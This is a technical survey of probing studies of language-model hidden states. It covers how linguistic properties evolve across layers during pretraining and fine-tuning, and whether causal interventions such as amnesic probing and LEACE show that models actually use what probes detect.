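Accuracy on dictionary forms falls during pretraining, but the finished Pythia model still contains the information. A linear probe identifies the form 98% of the time at the bottom of the network and 77% at the top. Part of the decline in the upper layers comes from information that is still there but that the linear probe can't read, since a small network does better on those layers. Running both probes at every checkpoint would show whether the gap between them widens during pretraining.

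### When the last layer of a small model deteriorates

In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024) probed every layer of three small Pythia models throughout pretraining. Four of their five tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the fifth was to judge whether it is a joke. They averaged each sentence's token representations and measured compression with the online code.

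In the 160-million-parameter model, compression at the last layer drops clearly after about 167 billion tokens, just over halfway through pretraining, while compression at the other layers stays steady. Last-layer compression also declines in the 70-million-parameter model, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Much of the difference between layers doesn't show up in accuracy. On one grammar task, the layers of the finished 160-million-parameter model average 97.6% accuracy, but their compression ranges from 2.1 to 10.

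The task described as purely semantic is less informative because its negative examples are news headlines and similar text, so vocabulary alone could separate many of them from jokes. That may be why compression on this task is high in every group of layers.

They suggest that the last layer forgets linguistic information as it specialises in masked language modelling. Pythia is trained to predict the next token instead, but one could make the same argument about that objective. A better objection is that small Pythia models also get worse at predicting text late in training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at completing passages fell from 40.3% at its best checkpoint to 38.0% at the end, and its accuracy on science questions from 79.6% to 73.4%.

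Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states, which approaches 1 when the vectors point the same way. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the last layer's average rises abruptly at about the time performance drops. They trace the problem to hidden states with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions, which is too few for the output layer to represent the full range of next-token probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this bottleneck also slows training.

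Probe performance at the last layer can fall while language modelling improves, as in XLM-R, or while it worsens, as in small Pythia models. Plotting the pretraining loss beside the grid distinguishes the two cases. In the Pythia models, the property might also still be present but harder for a probe to read because the vectors are nearly parallel. Subtracting the mean vector, rescaling and retraining the probe would test this.

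### Fine-tuning as a second time axis

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model rather than an untrained one. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: MNLI (classifying how two sentences are logically related), SQuAD (answering questions about Wikipedia passages) and dependency parsing. The table gives the change in probe F1 for five of their eight probing tasks.

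| Change in F1, in points | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Constituents | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependencies | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relations | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, and the last column supports that. They also describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which is about 0.7 points. This is true of most of the MNLI column, but the 2.9-point loss on semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD is four times as large.

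To find out which layers changed, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels:

1. Choose 5,000 tokens and compute their hidden states at the same layer of both models.
2. Within each model, compute the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens.
3. Correlate the two sets of similarities. A value near 1 means that the tokens have nearly the same arrangement in both models, even if the directions have rotated.

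After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation with the original model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, and the parser began to differ at layers 4 and 5. Changes in a layer don't prove that the task required them, so the researchers also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. On MNLI, performance didn't fall much unless they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, it fell noticeably when they left three or fewer layers unfrozen.

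Fine-tuning changed the hidden states more for text from the task than for Wikipedia sentences. Linguistic probing usually uses sentences from other corpora, so it may underestimate how much the model has changed on task text.

### Thirty checkpoints at one layer

Comparing only the start and end of fine-tuning can miss changes in between. In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging, constituency parsing, dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, question answering and paraphrase identification. They fine-tuned for three epochs on each task, with five seeds, and saved ten checkpoints per epoch. At each checkpoint, they trained Hewitt and Manning's tree probes on layer 7.

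Fine-tuning on either kind of parsing made the trees much easier to recover within the first checkpoints, and the improvement lasted. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging made them harder to recover throughout. The paper suggests that a tagger can rely on neighbouring words without the tree. Semantic role labelling lowered the share of correct links by about 12 points almost immediately, while question answering and paraphrase identification lowered it more slowly.

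Pérez-Mayos and colleagues infer that fine-tuning does not always preserve syntax, but that it mostly does for tasks closer to semantics. The 12-point drop fits the first conclusion better than the second. For the three semantic tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances stayed fairly stable, so the models seem to still encode the tree, but less exactly.

The study probed only layer 7, so its curves can't show whether the syntax became easier to read at another layer, such as layer 5. The time axis also differs between tasks. Each epoch has ten checkpoints, so a task with a smaller training set has fewer updates between checkpoints. The paper gives this as the probable reason why the curves for tagging and one of the parsers drop at the start.

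### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet after fine-tuning

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They trained linear probes on every layer to predict part of speech, phrase chunks and semantic tags.

In BERT, the linguistic scores generally held steady up to layer 9, although after fine-tuning on MNLI they began to fall between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet they began to fall at layer 5, and by the top layer they had dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. At their best layers, both models stayed within 2% of their original scores. So most of the information about these properties that the top layers lost could still be read from lower layers.

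Probing all the layers together leads to the same conclusion. Durrani and colleagues ranked all 9,984 numbers in a token's 13 hidden states by how useful they were for predicting part of speech. After XLNet was fine-tuned on question inference, accuracy using the top 5% fell only from 96.5% to 94.7%. Accuracy using the bottom 5% fell from 91.2% to 10.3%, so the part-of-speech information had become far less redundant.

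They also found that the most useful numbers shifted to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, which they interpret as knowledge moving there. But if the upper layers become useless, the top-ranked numbers must come from the lower layers, even if nothing there has improved.

The scores held up better in the higher layers after fine-tuning on semantic similarity, textual entailment and paraphrase than after sentiment, question inference or MNLI. The paper infers that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. Dataset size is a simpler explanation, since those three tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples each and the others have more than 60,000. With identical fine-tuning settings, the larger datasets mean many more updates. Stopping every run after the same number of updates would distinguish between the two explanations.

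Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression at every layer before and after fine-tuning BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on MNLI for five epochs. Their appendix makes it possible to compare the last layer with the best one:

| Compression | Best layer before | Best layer after | Layer 12 before | Layer 12 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies, BERT | 15.3 (layer 8) | 13.8 (layer 7) | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Dependencies, XLNet | 14.1 (layer 6) | 13.5 (layer 6) | 7.3 | 3.1 |
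| Dependencies, ELECTRA | 16.2 (layer 8) | 15.2 (layer 8) | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Named entities, BERT | 16.9 (layer 9) | 15.6 (layer 8) | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Named entities, XLNet | 15.5 (layer 4) | 15.9 (layer 5) | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Named entities, ELECTRA | 16.9 (layer 6) | 16.0 (layer 5) | 14.1 | 11.2 |

They correctly conclude that XLNet forgets the most in its final layers. But BERT loses more when the models are compared at their best layers. Its best dependency score falls by 9%, compared with 4% for XLNet, and its best entity score falls by 8%, while XLNet's rises by 3%. A ranking of models by how much they forget would therefore depend on which layer the researcher chose.

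XLNet's results on the two tasks also need different explanations. Entity scores rise at every layer from 4 to 9 and collapse from layer 10 upwards, so entity information can still be extracted from layers 4 to 9. Dependency scores fall at every layer above 0, so the information hasn't simply moved to another layer. We can't tell from compression whether the dependency information is lost or only harder to extract, because the measure includes the effort of learning. If a larger probe with plenty of data reached the old accuracy, that would show the information is still there.

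BERT's dependency scores also fall at every layer above 0, while Durrani and colleagues' accuracies mostly stay steady up to layer 9. The probing tasks differ, but compression may also capture changes that accuracy misses.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

These studies all fine-tuned models of about 100 million parameters on a single task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports results for six newer left-to-right models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. At the five depths reported, linear-probe accuracy on inflection never differs by more than 2 points between a model and its instruction-tuned version.

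Accuracy on dictionary forms changes a little more. At the top layer, it is 2 to 6 points higher after tuning in four pairs and almost unchanged in the other two. No pair shows the collapse seen in XLNet. However, the two versions of Gemma 2 already differ by 4 points at the lowest layer, and those of the smaller Qwen2.5 by 3. Instruction tuning probably changes the input embeddings very little, so some of the gains at the top may be noise. Repeating the comparison with several probe seeds and data splits would determine whether they are. Adding dependencies and coreference would show whether properties that need more context are equally stable.

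## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

After "the keys to the cabinet", a probe may read both that "keys" is plural and that "cabinet" is singular. Only the first fact should affect whether the model predicts "is" or "are". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of example to separate properties that govern the next word from properties that only vary with the text. A layer curve can't separate them, because a probe could score equally well on both. To find out which property the model uses, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the model's predictions change.

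### Properties that the training task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence-inference models on data in which a given property could not help predict the answer. For tense, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then froze each model and trained a probe on sentences in both tenses. The results below are for an LSTM that averages its hidden states.

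| Probe accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ordinary pairs | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Model trained with the property held constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, holding tense constant made almost no difference to accuracy.

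The study shows that a probe can score high on a property even when that property is useless for the training task. But the models it tested were small and trained on one narrow task. Tense and number do help a language model predict words, so the study doesn't show that BERT ignores them.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by deleting a property from BERT's hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. The deletion works as follows:

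1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state the directions that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier does about as well as always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited hidden states to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the originals.

For a single direction w of length 1, step 2 is

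h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now w · h′ = 0, as it is for every other edited vector. Several rounds are necessary because another classifier can often find the same property along other directions.

The first experiment edited BERT-base's last layer, with the target word visible in the input. Before the edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

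| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

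The last two rows are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this point. A probe for phrase boundaries scores well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing the boundary information doesn't hurt word prediction at all.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance (p = 0.87). Recalculated from the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is −0.09. With only six properties, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The losses also aren't directly comparable, because one removal took out 738 directions and another took out 22. When each loss is measured against its random control, the correlation is about 0.6, which is also not significant.

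Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing the 96 attention heads in GPT-2 that were most useful for each of five properties. But ranking the properties by damage instead of probe accuracy only moves part of speech from first to third, and the rank correlation is 0.7. Removing 96 random heads did nearly as much damage, raising the model's loss by 3.52, compared with 3.62 to 4.22 for the chosen heads. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence than either correlation that a high probe score doesn't guarantee use.

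### Damage to other information

Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the hidden state, so we can learn little about dependencies from the collapse in the first row. The random control is meant to detect this problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and for two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones.

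They also tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other hidden states to the average for that label. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average hidden state. Its method makes those averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

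| Word accuracy (94.1% before) | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random control | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random control | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random control | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

These results come from a single run, but the differences are large. All three properties still matter for word prediction, though much less than the original method suggested. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 85 points with the original method, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. As one would expect, when mean projection removed coarse part of speech, accuracy dropped by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and by only 5 on nouns.

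The random control only partly addresses the objection, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the vectors change. In a version of the experiment with masked words, hidden states had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.81 after mean projection for dependency labels, compared with 0.97 after the random control. A stricter control would remove directions that change the vectors by the same amount.

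In a second control, the original study attached the correct label to each edited hidden state and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing dependency labels had also destroyed other information. The correct label is a useful hint even for an undamaged model, so full recovery is weaker evidence that the edit removed only the label.

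Even LEACE can do unintended damage. In one experiment, *LEACE* removes part of speech from the input to every layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Prediction loss rises from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 0.66 when random directions are removed instead. A baseline that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than that baseline, so the later layers probably can't process the edited vectors properly.

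### Removal at each layer

To compare layers, Elazar and colleagues removed a property at one layer of BERT and let the remaining layers run as usual. The most important layer depended on whether the target word was visible:

| Input and removal method | Layer where removing coarse part of speech hurts most |
|---|---|
| Word visible, repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 11 |
| Word visible, repeated projection (*LEACE*) | 6 |
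| Word visible, LEACE | 11 |
| Word masked, repeated projection (Elazar and colleagues) | around 3, and 12 |

When the word is visible in BERT's input, a probe can read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information at layer 11 lowers word-prediction accuracy by 41 points. When the word is masked, a probe reads part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, yet removing it does the most harm around layer 3. In both cases, the effect of removal varies across layers differently from the probe's accuracy. Probing studies usually leave the word visible, while BERT learned mainly from masked words, so a researcher should use the same kind of input to measure probe accuracy and the effect of removal.

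The exact layers are less certain. The two studies' results differ by five layers with the same removal method, and Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the masked and visible results because they removed a different number of directions for each.

Later layers can also rebuild what the experimenter removed. With the word visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was removed from a higher layer. A small effect at layer 4 may therefore mean that the model recovered the property, rather than that it didn't use it. The peak at layer 11 may occur partly because only one layer remains to rebuild the property.

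### Steering judged by a probe

Instead of removing a property, a researcher can change its value. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani shifted hidden states from one inflection to another. To turn "jumped" into an "-ing" form, they added the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes:

h′ = h + α (μ_ing − μ_ed)

where α sets the strength. They then checked whether a linear probe changed its prediction. Across 1,000 test words, it did so 98% to 100% of the time at every layer of most models.

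According to the paper's abstract, steering works less well in the middle layers of strongly compressed models, where a few directions account for most of the variance, although probe accuracy stays high. The detailed results don't support that explanation. In GPT-2, Pythia and the smaller Qwen2.5, a single direction explains 90% of the variance at the middle layer, but the only exception the paper names is DeBERTa-v3-large, whose middle layer needs 635 of 1,024 directions to explain the same share. In that model, steering suddenly weakens at about 75% of the depth, while the probe still scores 96%.

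A more basic limitation is that the probe judged success, and the model's output played no part. If w_ing and w_ed are the probe's weights for the two classes, the shift changes the gap between their scores by

α (w_ing − w_ed) · (μ_ing − μ_ed)

A probe that separates the classes will normally make this number positive, so a large enough α changes the probe's prediction regardless of how the model would have used the vector. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they didn't measure effects on the model's output. They could have tested whether the model uses what the probe finds by putting the shifted vector back into the model. If it does, shifting "keys" to the singular should make "is" more likely after "the keys to the cabinet", and shifting "cabinet" to the plural should change little.

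A good probe can still fail that test. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process images and text. Probes found the relevant information in both, but changing the hidden states along the probed direction had the intended effect in only one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truthfulness probe into smaller features. The features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's answers only about a third as often as features chosen partly by how active they were.

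### Comparing probes with prompted answers

Another approach is to ask the model about the property. *When Models Know More Than They Say* compares probes with prompts on two ranking tasks. One is to find lines in Augustine's Latin sermons that mirror a given line, and the other is to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when all the correct answers come first.

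| Mean average precision | Mirrored lines | Story analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between the lines, no model | 0.98 | – |

The paper concludes that Llama encodes the mirrored lines but can't use them when prompted. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe may have had information the prompted model lacked. Mirrored lines are usually close together, and hidden states computed from a whole sermon can reveal how close. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to hide that clue.

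The agreement on stories is just as hard to interpret. The prompted Llama models chose the correct story over an incorrect one only 45% to 49% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A score of 0.35 may therefore be close to chance, and the probe and the prompt may agree because neither finds the analogies. A fairer comparison would run each passage through the model separately and give the probe and the prompt the same candidates.

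### Adding an intervention to a curve

For a layer curve, the researcher can plot a second line showing how much word prediction suffers when the property is missing from each layer, after subtracting a control of matched size. The two lines together allow more specific conclusions:

| Probe score | Effect beyond the control | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The model's predictions depend on the removed directions |
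| High | None | There is no evidence of use at this layer, though later layers may rebuild the property |
| Low | Large | The model uses something the probe reads poorly, or the removal damaged other information |

The third case occurs in a vision model that counts objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that hidden states in the model's middle layers affected its answer, although a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the last layers, the count was easy to decode from the same image regions but had no effect on the answer. Intervening only on layers where the probe does well saves computation but would miss those middle layers, so a few low-scoring layers are worth testing too.

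Intervening at each checkpoint can show whether the model starts using a property later in training than a probe first detects it. The researcher has to remove the directions that each checkpoint's own probe reads, because correct answers alone wouldn't show that the model relies on those directions. Loss measures the effect better than accuracy does, since an early checkpoint predicts few words correctly and its accuracy can't fall far.

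Without an intervention, a researcher can safely say how well a particular probe predicts the property from a given layer or checkpoint compared with the baselines, but not that the model itself needs the property to predict the next word. The probe's result is still enough for someone who wants to feed the hidden states to another system, a use that Ravichander and colleagues also consider appropriate for probing.
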